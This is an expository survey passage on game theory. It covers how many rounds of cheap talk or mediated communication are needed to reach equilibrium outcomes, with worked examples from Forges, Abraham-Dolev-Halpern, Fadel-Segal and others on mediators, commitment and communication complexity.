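The idea of grouping distant types comes from Krishna and Morgan's conversation, in which the sender first says "middle" or "extreme". Golosov and colleagues show that some such grouping is necessary, because the receiver soon stops learning if the types that send the same message always form an interval.

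Their main theorem assumes quadratic losses and two fully patient players, and it covers only small biases, certain priors and certain numbers of periods. A continuous-time version covers nearly all priors and larger biases if the expert is impatient, the receiver is patient enough and the horizon is long enough. As the receiver becomes perfectly patient, its average loss goes to zero.

### When each side can commit to its signals

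Rounds can also matter when players commit to how they will reveal information. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade*, a buyer and a seller take turns disclosing the results of tests of their own value or cost. They design the tests but can't misreport the results. Each message counts as a round, and either side can credibly refuse to listen to a message that would lower its expected payoff.

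Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The buyer values the item at 6 with probability 1/3 and at 3 otherwise. After the messages, the seller sets a price. Trade is always worthwhile, but without talk a seller with a cost of 2 asks for 6 and often fails to sell.

If only the buyer sends a message, the best test leaves the seller believing that the value is high with probability 1/4 or 1/2. A seller whose cost is 2 asks for 3 at the lower probability but still asks for 6 at the higher one, so some sales fail.

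In a two-message conversation, the seller goes first. With probability 1/4, the seller's test reveals that the cost is 0. Otherwise, the buyer's belief that the cost is 2 rises to 2/3. In the first case, the buyer says nothing and the price is 3. In the second, the buyer's test moves the seller's belief that the value is high to 1/4 with probability 8/9 and to 1 with probability 1/9. The seller asks for 3 if that belief is 1/4 and 6 if it is 1, and the item always sells.

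| | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 2.17 | 0.50 | 2.67 |
| Buyer only | 2.17 | 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Seller, then buyer | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 |

Two messages are always enough for efficient trade when the buyer has two possible values, but may not be when the buyer has three. For example, if the values are 3, 6 and 12, equally likely, and the seller's cost is 2 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise, the expected gains from trade after two messages are 98/15, slightly below the efficient 99/15. The paper conjectures that finitely many messages are enough whenever there are finitely many values and costs.

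The players would not be willing to send these messages without commitment, so this need for a third message is not a lower bound for cheap talk. A buyer with the high value gains 3 if the seller believes the value is probably low, and nothing if the seller knows it is high. If the buyer could choose what to report, it would never admit to the high value. With commitment, each type no longer has to be indifferent between the messages it sends. A test only has to be worthwhile on average, before the buyer knows its result.

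Round counts for games with evidence or repeated decisions likewise do not establish how many rounds the same game needs with cheap talk alone. When claims can be proved, equilibrium does not require a type to do at least as well with its own message as it would with a proof it cannot produce. When an expert advises on several decisions, the expert compares whole sequences of actions and can make later advice depend on what the receiver has done.

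Commitment also changes the method of proof. A player who can commit gets the concave envelope of its payoff, which is the lowest concave function of the listener's belief that is nowhere below the payoff. We can therefore work backwards from the last message, taking envelopes with respect to the two players' beliefs in turn. This resembles the alternating averages behind $D_1, D_2, D_3$ and so on, but each envelope maximises the speaker's average payoff, whereas a cheap talk report must keep every type's payoff fixed.

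The paper applies this method to a game between two spies, Sally and Bob, who each serve one of two countries with equal probability. Sally decides whether to cooperate with Bob or expose him. If they serve the same country, cooperation gives each a payoff of 1 and exposure gives each −1. If they serve different countries, cooperation gives Sally −2 and Bob 2, and exposure gives Sally 2 and Bob −2.

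| Messages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.738 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| Bob | −1.500 | −0.166 | −0.166 | −0.107 | −0.107 | −0.077 | −0.075 |

Two spies each want to know whether the other is a friend, but an enemy wants to pass for one. So they reveal their loyalties a little at a time, revealing more when they are more certain about each other. Both still benefit from the sixth message.

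## How many rounds does it take to do without a mediator?

Two rounds of talk do as well as the best mediator when an expert's bias is small, but no conversation with a deadline can match the mediator when the bias is larger. In other games, the answer depends mainly on the number of players. Four or more players can replace a mediator with a fixed number of rounds. Three may need talk without a deadline, and two often can't replace the mediator even with that.

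### What a mediator can achieve

In a sender-receiver game, a mediator follows a rule that both players know. Let $q(a\,|\,k)$ be the probability of recommending action $a$ after a report of type $k$. The rule is a communication equilibrium if the sender is willing to be honest and the receiver is willing to obey. Honesty requires, for all types $k$ and $k'$,

$$\sum_a q(a\,|\,k)\,U^k(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a q(a\,|\,k')\,U^k(a).$$

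Obedience requires, for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

$$\sum_k p^k q(a\,|\,k)\,V^k(a) \;\ge\; \sum_k p^k q(a\,|\,k)\,V^k(a').$$

The weights $p^k q(a\,|\,k)$ are proportional to the receiver's beliefs after hearing the recommendation. If both players have types and actions, a player could lie about their type and then disobey the recommendation, so the inequalities have to cover every such combination.

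These inequalities are linear in $q$, so the best communication equilibrium for either player solves a linear program, which makes mediation much easier to analyse than conversation.

No conversation can achieve more than a mediator can. For any equilibrium of any conversation, with or without a deadline, a mediator could ask the sender for its type, simulate the conversation in private, and tell the receiver only which action it led to. The sender gains nothing by lying to this mediator, because lying has the same effect as imitating another type throughout the conversation, which gains nothing in equilibrium. The receiver's action was optimal after every transcript that led to it, so it is still optimal when the receiver doesn't see the transcript. Game theorists call this argument the revelation principle.

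The reverse is false, as the forecasting game shows. No conversation in that game, however long, can give type 2 more than 3. Suppose a mediator uses the following rule.

| Report | 0% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | never | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Type 2 | 70% | 25% | 5% |

Type 1 expects 5 if it is honest and 3.7 if it lies, and type 2 expects 3.6 if it is honest and 3 if it lies. The three recommendations lead the receiver to beliefs of 0%, 33% and 71%, and in each case the recommended forecast is the closest one. Type 2 therefore gets 3.6, while type 1 gets the same 5 as in the two-round conversation. The receiver gets 22.56 points, down from 24.25.

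### Salamanca's job candidate

Salamanca's version of the job interview shows how a mediator helps. The prior probability of the creative type is 2/5, and each type gets 2 from the local administrative task, 0 from the exotic administrative one, 3 from the exotic creative one and 1 from the local creative one. Forges reports in her survey that the best a mediator can do for the candidate is to recommend tasks as follows.

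| Report | Local administrative | Exotic creative | Local creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | never | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Administrative | 1/2 | 1/2 | never |

The candidate gets 2.5 from either report, so he has no incentive to lie. The exotic creative task is recommended equally often for both types, so that recommendation leaves the employer assigning probability 1/2 to each type, and at that belief the task is one of the employer's best choices. The other two recommendations reveal the type, and the employer is happy to follow them.

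In a one-round conversation, the message that leads to a belief of 1/2 can be worth only 2 to the candidate, because otherwise the candidate would always send it. With a mediator, the candidate chooses only a report and must accept the draw that follows. The employer can always assign the exotic creative task at a belief of 1/2, because a creative report also carries the risk of the local creative task.

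| | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0 | 3.6 |
| One round, beliefs of 0 and 1/2 | 2 | 3.8 |
| One round, beliefs of 0 and 3/4 | 2 | 4.33 |
| Best mediator for the candidate | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Best test, with commitment | 2.8 | 3.8 |

(The survey gives the employer 59/15, or about 3.93, in the second row. But the beliefs there are the same as with the best test, so the employer's payoff must be the same too.)

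More rounds would not raise the candidate's payoff above 2, because the candidate's payoffs don't depend on the type, so talking longer can't give the candidate what the mediator does here. But the employer might prefer to have no mediator. In the third row, the employer chooses each of the two creative tasks with probability 1/2 at a belief of 3/4 and gets more than with the mediator.

### When a mediator helps a sender whose payoffs ignore the type

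For senders of this kind, Corrao and Dai found a short way to express the honesty condition. Let $\mu$ be the receiver's belief after the recommendation, $p$ the prior, and $v$ the sender's payoff. With two types, the condition is that belief and payoff are uncorrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(\mu-p)\,v]=0.$$

If a candidate's payoff tended to be higher when the employer thought the candidate was creative, every candidate would claim to be creative, and they would all claim the opposite if it tended to be lower. One round of talk has the stricter requirement that the payoff be the same at every belief a message can lead to.

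In Salamanca's example, the mediator leads to beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 30%, 60% and 10%, and the payoffs are 2, 3 and 1. These satisfy the condition, since

$$0.3(-0.4)(2) + 0.6(0.1)(3) + 0.1(0.6)(1) = 0.$$

The condition also gives a quick proof that no mediator can do better. One can check task by task that every payoff $v$ available at a belief $\mu$ satisfies

$$(2-3\mu)\,v \le 4-5\mu.$$

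We now average both sides. The average belief is 0.4, and belief and payoff are uncorrelated, so the left side averages to $0.8$ times the candidate's expected payoff. The right side averages to 2, so the candidate's expected payoff is at most 2.5.

Corrao and Dai also prove that a mediator can do as well as commitment to a test only when one round of talk already does. Suppose the sender's payoff varies from one recommendation to another. A sender who could commit to a test could make each recommendation slightly more likely if its payoff is above average and slightly less likely if it is below, in proportion to its distance from the average. The average belief would still equal the prior, because payoff and belief are uncorrelated, and the sender would get more. So the mediator does worse than commitment unless the payoff is constant, in which case the sender doesn't need the mediator.

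In games with finitely many actions, for almost every prior, a mediator beats one round of talk exactly when moving away from the prior in some direction leads first to a belief worth more to the sender than the best one-round payoff, and then to one worth less. For the job candidate, moving up from the prior of 2/5 leads to a belief of 1/2, worth 3, and then to a belief of 1, worth 1. The risk of the worse outcome gives the candidate a reason to be honest, and this risk can be small because the belief that produces that outcome is far from the prior.

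The broker on commission fails this test. In the direction of fund A, some beliefs are worth 3 to the broker, but no beliefs beyond them are worth less than the 2 that the broker gets from one round. In the direction of fund B, no beliefs are worth more than 2. A mediator would therefore not help the broker.

### Two actions or three

Whether a mediator helps also depends on how many actions the receiver has. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares a mediator with conversations of any length when the sender's payoffs may depend on the type. If the receiver has only two actions, a mediator can't raise either player's best equilibrium payoff.

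The sender's types fall into two groups, those that prefer action 0 and those that prefer action 1. All types in a group must face the same odds of each action, because a type with worse odds of its preferred action would report a type with better odds. The mediator can therefore learn at most which group the sender belongs to. If the receiver is willing to do what each group wants, the sender can name its preferred action, and this is the best equilibrium for both players. If not, every communication equilibrium gives all types the same odds, which the players can produce without talking. One round is therefore enough for the best payoffs.

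A mediator can still matter to someone outside the game. In one example from the literature, the two types are equally likely and the sender wants the action to match the type. The receiver gets 1 for a match, 1/2 for action 0 when the type is 1, and 0 for action 1 when the type is 0. An outsider benefits only when the receiver takes action 1 and the type is 0. A mediator can recommend action 1 whenever the type is 1 and half the time when it is 0. After that recommendation, the receiver believes the type is 1 with probability 2/3, which is just enough for the receiver to follow it. The outsider then benefits with overall probability 1/4.

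No conversation ever benefits the outsider. We can prove this with the same kind of function as in the forecasting game. Let $p$ be the belief in type 1 and $u$ the probability that type 0 gets action 0. The function

$$\max(1-u,\ 0)\cdot\max\left(\tfrac23-p,\ 0\right)$$

is zero at every endpoint, because the receiver takes action 0 at any belief below 2/3. At the prior of 1/2 it is positive unless $u = 1$.

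With three actions, a mediator can help both players at once. In Arieli and colleagues' example, the types 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. The sender gets 1 if the action equals the type. The receiver gets 1 if the action is the next number after the type, with 0 following 2. All other payoffs are 0. A mediator who recommends the sender's or the receiver's favourite action with equal probability gives each player 1/2.

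In any conversation, both players get less than that. Their payoffs must be equal, because if the receiver's were higher, the sender could match it by always posing as the previous type, and if the sender's were higher, the receiver could match it by always taking the next action instead. Since the payoffs never add up to more than 1, neither can exceed 1/2.

Suppose both were exactly 1/2. The players would then have to avoid the one action for each type that is worth nothing to either of them. The receiver would always end up ruling out exactly one type and finding the other two equally likely, and the type ruled out would determine the action. The sender could exploit this by posing as a randomly chosen type until the conversation was about to rule one out. With probability 1/3, ruling that type out would lead to the sender's favourite action, and the sender would let it happen. Otherwise,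 the sender would keep that type in play for the rest of the conversation and still get its favourite action half the time. This plan is worth

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23,$$

so the supposed equilibrium fails.

The authors believe this was the first example with finitely many types and actions in which a mediator makes both players better off than any conversation does. The job interview doesn't qualify, because the employer does better in some one-round equilibria than with the mediator.

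### One message, with signals arranged in advance

Forges showed in 1985 that a single message can replace the mediator if the players receive suitable private signals before they talk. The signals are correlated with each other but independent of the sender's type. The result is an application of Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

In the job interview, the candidate needs only two messages, L and R. L always leads to the local administrative task. Before the interview, a device draws a cell from the following table with the probability shown. It shows the candidate only the row and the employer only the column.

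| | R leads to the exotic creative task | R leads to the local creative task |
|---|---|---|
| Say R if creative, L if administrative | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Say R whatever the type | 1/2 | never |

The conversation gives the same odds as the mediator. A creative candidate always says R, which leads to the exotic task three quarters of the time. An administrative candidate says L half the time and R otherwise, and R then always leads to the exotic creative task.

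Both players are willing to follow their instructions. A candidate in the first row gets 2 from L and expects $(3+1)/2=2$ from R, so is indifferent. A candidate in the second row knows that R gives 3, so says R. An employer in the second column knows that only a creative candidate would say R, so the local creative task is best. An employer in the first column initially thinks the candidate is twice as likely to be in the first row as in the second. After hearing R, this employer thinks the two rows are equally likely, so the exotic creative task is among the best choices.

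The signals must be private. If the candidate saw the employer's column as well, every type would say R in the first column and L in the second. A jointly controlled lottery can't provide private signals, because both players see its result.

Forges proved that this works for every communication equilibrium of a sender-receiver game, although the number of messages depends on the equilibrium. With such signals, any length of conversation, from one round to talk without a deadline, gives the same set of payoffs as a mediator. Her 1985 paper also contains a game in which, without such signals, no conversation of any length achieves everything a mediator can.

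Vida and Forges raise the objection that the players have merely swapped one mediator for another. They reply that the new device sends its signals without receiving any information from the players, so the players' types stay private.

### When both players have something to reveal

With two informed players, private signals can still replace a mediator, but one round may no longer be enough. Vida and Forges show this with a game about sharing a secret.

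Each player privately receives 0 or 1, at random. The secret is 0 if the two numbers are equal and 1 if they differ, so neither player can learn anything about it from their own number alone. After talking, each player guesses the secret. A player gets 6 for being the only one to guess right, 3 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong and −2 for being the only one to guess wrong.

Each player also has a code that authenticates their number, and the other player can recognise the codes for both possible numbers. A player who wants to lie must guess the code for the other number and has a 1/4 chance of getting it right.

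A mediator can give both players 3 by asking for the numbers and codes, checking them, and telling both players the secret. If a code is wrong, the mediator recommends guesses at random. A liar who picks the right code can mislead the other player and get 6. Otherwise the liar knows nothing and gets $7/4$ on average, so lying is worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot 6+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac74\approx 2.81,$$

which is less than 3.

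No conversation with a deadline can replace the mediator here, even if the players receive private signals in advance. Suppose both players must always know the secret after round $T$, but one of them sometimes doesn't know it after round $T-1$. That player depends on the other's last message. The other player can send a random message instead and still receive everything it needs to learn the secret, so it is sometimes the only one to guess right. The codes may expose the deviation, but by then it is too late to punish it.

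Vida and Forges solve this problem by hiding which round matters. The device that sends the advance signals picks that round at random. In every round, the players exchange coded messages and labels that match only in the chosen round. Each player therefore learns that a round mattered only after sending its own message. In any other round, the messages reveal nothing, and a player who spots a false one can end the conversation and punish the sender.

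For a rough calculation, suppose each round has a 1/4 chance of being the real one and the players notice every false message. A cheater gets at most 6 in the real round. In any other round, the honest player stops the talk and guesses at random, so the cheater gets 7/4. Cheating is again worth at most 2.81, so an average of four such rounds is enough.

The method works for essentially every communication equilibrium of every finite two-player game, provided each player gets strictly more than the other could hold it to by refusing to cooperate. The conversation ends with probability one, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

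### Four players can arrange the signals themselves

In a paper published in 1992, Imre Bárány proved that four or more players can produce the private signals just by talking, when nobody starts with private information. In *Universal Mechanisms* (1990), Forges combined his method with her earlier result, so that players with private information first create the signals and then use them in place of a mediator.

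*Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) gives a simple example of how players can draw a joint plan without anyone seeing all of it. In the example, Players 1 and 2 want to draw a plan at random from a list so that Player 3 learns only her own part.

1. Player 1 privately picks two random reorderings of the list, $\sigma$ and $\alpha$, and Player 2 privately picks an entry $x$. The chosen plan is $\sigma(x)$, which neither of them knows.
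2. Player 1 tells Player 2 the effect of applying $\sigma$ and then $\alpha$. This says nothing about $\sigma$ alone, because $\alpha$ is random.
3. Player 2 applies the combined reordering to $x$ and tells Player 3 the result, which is the chosen plan in disguise.
4. Player 1 gives Player 3 a table that converts each disguised plan into Player 3's own action.

The weak point is the third step, where Player 2 could pass on the wrong entry. Bárány solves this by having two players send each message. If the two versions differ, the receiver stops the talk, the players check the record of past messages, and they punish the cheat. Gerardi notes two weaknesses, which Elchanan Ben-Porath had pointed out. Punishing the cheat may hurt the punishers, and a player who notices a discrepancy may prefer to keep quiet.

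Gerardi has three players send each message, and the receiver believes the majority. A single cheat then can't change what the receiver believes, so players don't need to punish cheating. The method takes a fixed number of steps and needs at least five players. It gives a sequential equilibrium, in which every player's choice is optimal even after someone has departed from the plan. If the players have private information, every combination of types must have positive probability. These methods also require the mediator's probabilities to be rational numbers.

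Ben-Porath took a different approach that needs only three players. It applies when the game without talk has an equilibrium that every type of every player likes less than what the mediator offers. If anyone cheats, all the players switch to that equilibrium. His conversation had a fixed length, which turned out to be a mistake.

### Why three players may need talk without a deadline

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) proves that no method with a fixed limit on rounds can replace the mediator in every three-player game, even when the players can punish someone who cheats.

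Their proof uses another secret. In a simplified version, the secret is 0 or 1, and each of the three players holds a share of it. One share reveals nothing, but any two determine the secret. Each player guesses the secret and gets −3 for a wrong guess, 1 if everyone is right, and 2 for a right guess when anyone else is wrong. A mediator can collect the three shares and announce the secret if they are consistent, or 0 if they are not. A player who makes the shares inconsistent by misreporting then expects at most −1/2, so everyone reports honestly and gets 1.

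If a conversation with a deadline could do the same, there would be a first round by the end of which all three players always know the secret. Before that round, one of them, say Player 1, sometimes doesn't know it. In that round, another player, say Player 3, can send the messages it would have sent with a different share that fits everything Player 1 has seen. Player 1 can't tell whether to believe Player 2 or Player 3 and sometimes gets the secret wrong. Player 3 still receives the others' messages, so it always gets the secret right. It sometimes gets 2 instead of 1 and never loses. The others can't deter it by threatening to stop cooperating, because it no longer needs them.

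A fourth player removes this difficulty. With four shares, any two of which determine the secret, Player 1 can identify a single false share because the other three agree, and can learn the secret from those three. With only three shares, Player 1 can tell that someone is lying but not who.

If the conversation has no deadline, three players who can punish cheating can replace any mediator. The expected number of rounds is finite and doesn't depend on their payoffs.

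### Coalitions and faulty players

Abraham and colleagues prove more general bounds for groups in which up to $k$ players may coordinate to their own advantage and up to $t$ others may do anything, through malice or malfunction. An ordinary equilibrium is the case $k=1$, $t=0$. The following bounds assume that players can message each other privately but have no public channel or cryptography.

| Number of players | $k=1$, $t=0$ | $k=1$, $t=1$ | Talk needed to replace a mediator |
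|---|---|---|---|
| More than $3k+3t$ | 4 or more | 7 or more | A fixed number of rounds |
| More than $2k+3t$, up to $3k+3t$ | 3 | 6 | With punishments, a finite expected number but no fixed limit; without them, no conversation is enough |
| $2k+3t$ or fewer | 2 | 5 or fewer | No conversation is enough |

A negative entry in the table means that in some games no method works, though one may work in others. Where the entry is that no conversation is enough, the players in those games can't even come arbitrarily close to the mediator's outcome.

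In the first row, the number of rounds depends on how complicated the mediator's calculation is. The same method works whatever the players' payoffs are, and the players don't need to know each other's payoffs. With $3k+3t$ players or fewer, no method has that advantage in every game.

Several of these proofs draw on Byzantine agreement, a computer science problem in which computers must agree on a value although some are faulty. Three computers can't do this reliably if one may be faulty. Abraham and colleagues construct games in which a player profits by behaving like a faulty computer whenever that would prevent agreement. A conversation that replaced the mediator in such a game would also solve the agreement problem, which is impossible.

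The bounds change if the players have a public channel or cryptography. With a public channel and more than $2k+2t$ players, the players can come as close as they like to the mediator's outcome in a fixed number of rounds. With cryptography, even two players can come close, but Abraham and colleagues prove that no limit on the expected number of rounds holds for all payoffs, even if the players can punish a cheat. If they can't, the expected number can also rise without limit as they demand a closer approximation. An earlier cryptographic method by Amparo Urbano and Jose Vila used a fixed number of rounds whatever the payoffs, so it can't be correct in general.

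### Four players instead of five, and messages without rounds

Gerardi's method needs five players, while the lower bound rules out only three or fewer. Geffner and Halpern (2023) closed this gap in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* by proving that four players are enough for a sequential equilibrium, and that more than $3k$ are enough when coalitions of up to $k$ players may deviate together.

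In their method, each player splits its type and a random number into shares and distributes them. The players then compute shares of everyone's recommended action without revealing the types, and send each player the shares of its own action. No coalition of $k$ players can learn anything extra or stop the others from finishing.

The hard part is to keep players following the plan after they notice that someone has cheated. A player who thought the others were now confused might want to take advantage. Geffner and Halpern give every coalition a belief they call paranoid. Its members always assume that anyone who cheated sent false messages only to them, and that the remaining players are therefore still following the plan correctly. A coalition with that belief can't gain by deviating. Sequential equilibrium allows the belief because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what players should think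 after an event that had probability zero.

The same paper reports a serious error in Ben-Porath's proof for three players. Ben-Porath published a correction in 2021 that covers four or more.

All these results assume that everyone's messages for a round arrive before the next round begins. If messages can take arbitrarily long, there are no rounds to count, and a player who stays silent looks the same as one whose message is late. Geffner and Halpern show that more than $4k$ players are enough to replace a mediator in that setting. Their earlier paper, *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021), shows that no smaller number is enough in general. When each player acts alone ($k=1$), the minimum is therefore five players.

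## Does the number of rounds matter when a planner can commit to a mechanism?

A mediator can only recommend actions, which the players may ignore. Mechanism design usually assumes a stronger planner, such as an auctioneer or an employer with an enforceable contract. This planner announces in advance how the outcome will depend on the messages and must keep to that rule. If messages are free, such a planner never needs more than one round.

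### One report is enough

Suppose a planner runs a long procedure with many rounds of questions, and the participants have an equilibrium in it. The planner could instead ask each participant for a single private report of their type and carry out the outcome the long procedure would have reached. By the revelation principle, reporting honestly is then an equilibrium. The obedience conditions that limit a mediator don't apply, because nobody has to be willing to follow a recommendation.

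In the forecasting game, for example, suppose the receiver can commit to a rule. After a report of type 2 it forecasts 0%. After a report of type 1 it forecasts 100% with probability 2/3 and 80% with probability 1/3. An honest type 1 then expects

$$\tfrac23\cdot 2+\tfrac13\cdot 8=4,$$

which is also what it would get by claiming to be type 2. Type 2 gets 3 from honesty and would expect 8/3 from lying. Both types are therefore willing to be honest, and the receiver gets 24.93 points, compared with 24.25 in the two-round conversation. No other rule does better for the receiver, however many rounds it uses.

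Without commitment, this rule fails. A receiver who was sure of type 1 would always forecast 100%. That forecast gives type 1 a payoff of only 2, so type 1 would claim to be type 2. The proof that the game needs two rounds assumes that the receiver always gives the forecast closest to its belief. A planner who can commit does not face that restriction, so the cheap talk lower bounds do not apply.

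The one-round result requires that the planner can make binding commitments about every relevant decision and that participants can fully describe their types at no cost. If either assumption fails, the number of rounds can matter again.

### When a contract covers only some decisions

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, studied a principal who deals with one informed agent and cannot fully commit in advance. They proved that the principal can still do as well as possible by asking for the agent's type and making honesty one of the agent's best strategies, although the agent may have to lie some of the time.

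In their example, an employer hires a worker who is equally likely to be either of two types. The contract sets a wage $w$ for each report, but the employer chooses the speed of work $y$ afterwards. The worker can refuse the contract and get 0.

| | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | $10y-y^2-w$ | $w-y^2/5$ |
| Type 2 | $10y-y^2/4-w$ | $w-y^2/6$ |

The wage is already fixed when the employer chooses the speed, so the employer ignores the strain on the worker. An employer sure of type 1 chooses a speed of 5, and one sure of type 2 chooses 20. If the worker is always honest, type 2 needs a wage of 67.5 to accept that speed rather than claim to be type 1. The employer then makes 26.25 on average.

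The employer does better by remaining in doubt. Suppose type 1 claims to be type 2 half the time. After a report of type 2, the employer puts probability 1/3 on type 1 and chooses a speed of 10. Wages of 5 and 20 give type 1 a payoff of zero after either report, so type 1 is willing to randomise. The employer makes 27.5, the most it can make with a single direct message.

Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, then let the worker report to a device that sometimes changes the report before the employer sees it. The best device always passes on a report of "type 2", but passes on a report of "type 1" only about 80% of the time and otherwise changes it to "type 2". Type 1 gains about 1 when the device passes on its report and loses about 4 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. If type 1 messaged the employer directly, it would never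 send "type 2", so direct messages can't produce the same result.

| What the employer can use | Employer's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Direct message, worker always honest | 26.25 |
| Direct message, type 1 sometimes lies | 27.5 |
| Best noisy device | 28.7 |
| Contract that also fixes the speed | 40.1 |

Bester and Strausz cite the results of Forges and of Krishna and Morgan as a reason to doubt that one direct message is always enough in such problems. Their own calculation compares one direct message with the best device, so it does not settle whether a longer conversation could bring the employer more than 27.5. Such a conversation cannot bring more than 28.7, because a device could simulate it and publish the transcript.

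Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, extend the analysis to a principal who deals with the same agent over many periods and can commit only to the current period's rules. They show that one private report per period is enough if a device converts it into a published belief about the agent's type. The outcome for that period depends on the report only through this belief. The principal can choose how much to learn now, knowing that it will use the information later.

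More rounds within a period would add nothing to such a device. But the device acts as a mediator, so the theorem does not determine how many rounds of ordinary conversation could replace it.

### When messages are costly

Full reports can be too long to be practical. In an auction of 30 objects, a bidder would have to report values for more than a billion bundles. Asking questions in sequence can require much less communication, because each answer need only cover what earlier answers have made relevant. However, participants who hear those answers can adapt their lies to them.

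Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, measure how many extra bits a planner needs when participants are selfish. They cite Forges's job market paper as a contrast, because the players in her game need many stages when nobody can commit. Fadel and Segal's planner can commit and could collect every bit in one stage, so the difficulty is the number of bits.

Their main example has a manager and an expert. Suppose the manager wants one of 1,024 possible results, which the expert considers equally likely. The expert knows which of 1,024 actions produces each result and has private preferences over the actions. The planner can make payments that depend on the messages but not on the result.

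If the expert is honest, the manager can name the result in 10 bits and the expert can name the action in another 10. A selfish expert would name their own favourite action instead. Payments can't prevent this for every set of preferences, because the planner doesn't know how strongly the expert prefers one action to another.

The planner can keep the expert honest by having the expert speak first and list the action for every result. The expert doesn't yet know which result the manager wants, so every action is equally likely to be chosen whatever list the expert gives. The expert therefore gains nothing by lying, but the list takes nearly 8,800 bits.

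Fadel and Segal prove that any procedure that keeps the expert honest needs at least 413 bits here. If the expert learns that the manager wants one of a smaller set of results before revealing which actions lead to that set, the expert can lie to make preferred actions more likely. The planner therefore can't save many bits by narrowing down the question until the expert has disclosed a lot. With $k$ possible results, the number of bits needed grows at least in proportion to $k$, compared with $\log k$ for an honest expert.

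They also prove that the increase is at most exponential. Any procedure that takes $b$ bits has at most $2^b-1$ points at which someone might have to choose the next bit. The participants can instead announce all at once what they would choose at every point, which takes at most $2^b-1$ bits and reaches the same outcome. Since nobody learns anything before speaking, suitable payments can make honesty optimal whenever the outcome rule allows it.

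These bounds assume participants' types are independent and each participant knows their own preferences. If the types are correlated, the communication needed to keep participants honest can be arbitrarily large, even when one bit would be enough if they were honest anyway.

### When the planner also has to find the right price

Honesty only has to be best for the expert on average, given what the expert knows. A stricter standard, ex post incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be best even for someone who knows everyone else's type. Hiding information doesn't help the planner meet this standard. The extra bits are used to calculate payments.

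In Fadel and Segal's example, two people compete for an object. The first values it at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second at any amount from 0 to 5. The first could report a value in two bits, and the second could then say in one bit who should get the object. These three bits are enough to find the efficient outcome, but not to charge the first person correctly.

The price has to be close to the second person's value, which the procedure doesn't reveal. If the price is 2.5 or less, a first person with a value of 3 will claim 4 when the second person's value is 3.5. If it is above 2.5, a first person with a value of 2 will claim 1 when the second person's value is 1.5. No three-bit procedure works, but a five-bit one does. Under the weaker standard, three bits suffice, because the price can be the second person's average value given that this value is below the first person's report.

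Fadel and Segal did not know whether the extra communication could also be exponential under the stricter standard. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) proved that it can be in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*. In their example, Bob's type is a string of $n$ bits, and Alice's type determines which bit matters. Alice can describe her type in about $\log n$ bits, and Bob can then name the outcome. But the gap between the prices of the first and last outcomes has to encode Bob's entire string, so any procedure that also finds the right prices needs about $n$ bits. Shahar Dobzinski and Shiri Ron independently found a similar example.

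The prices in that example need extreme precision, as do the expert's preferences in Fadel and Segal's. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) shows that, under the weaker standard, requiring honesty can make the communication exponentially longer even in a sale where the buyer's values have bounded precision.

### Short messages in a crowded market

Other researchers limit the length of messages and ask how many rounds even honest participants need. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) took up Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets handle scattered information better than central planners do. Their simplest market has $n$ people and $n$ items. Each person wants any one item from a private list, and the planner wants to satisfy as many people as possible. In each round, everyone simultaneously writes a short message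 on a public board.

A simple case shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose each of a million people wants the same 1,000 popular items and one item that no one else wants. They can't tell from their own lists which item only they want. If they each name an item from their list at random, only about 1,000 people name the item only they want, and at most 1,000 others can get a popular one, so at most about 2,000 people are satisfied. But everyone can now see which items are popular, so in a second round nearly everyone can name the item only they want.

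Dobzinski and colleagues prove that with $n$ people, one round of short messages can produce a matching that is worse than the best one by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. With $r$ rounds, a procedure using about $\log n$ bits per person per round comes within a factor of about $n^{1/(r+1)}$ of the best matching. For a million people, ignoring constants, this factor is 1,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with five.

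A form of ascending auction can get as close to the best matching as the planner likes in about $\log n$ rounds. In each round, everyone without an item names one at random from those whose value to them most exceeds the current price. Each named item goes to one of the people who named it, and its price rises slightly.

Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015), in *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, proved the first lower bound for more than one round. Their proof replaces each person's special item with a small market that contains the same problem, and repeats this once per round. People spend the first round finding out which small market is theirs, then face the same problem with one round fewer. With messages much shorter than a full list, $r$ rounds cannot guarantee a factor better than about $n^{1/5^{r+1}}$, so satisfying a constant share of the people who could be satisfied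 takes at least about $\log\log n$ rounds. Alon and colleagues conjectured that the true number is about $\log n$.

The gap is much smaller for auctions in which bidders can buy bundles of $m$ items. The results here assume subadditive bidders, who never value two bundles together at more than the sum of their separate values. A full report of these values would still need exponentially many bits, so the planner allows only messages whose length is polynomial in the numbers of items and bidders. Assadi (2017) proved in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* that $r$ rounds can't guarantee an approximation factor better than about $m^{1/(2r+1)}/r$. The proof uses small markets that overlap slightly, so exponentially many of them fit into a market that is only polynomially larger.

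The table gives factors up to constants and logarithms. A smaller factor means a better allocation.

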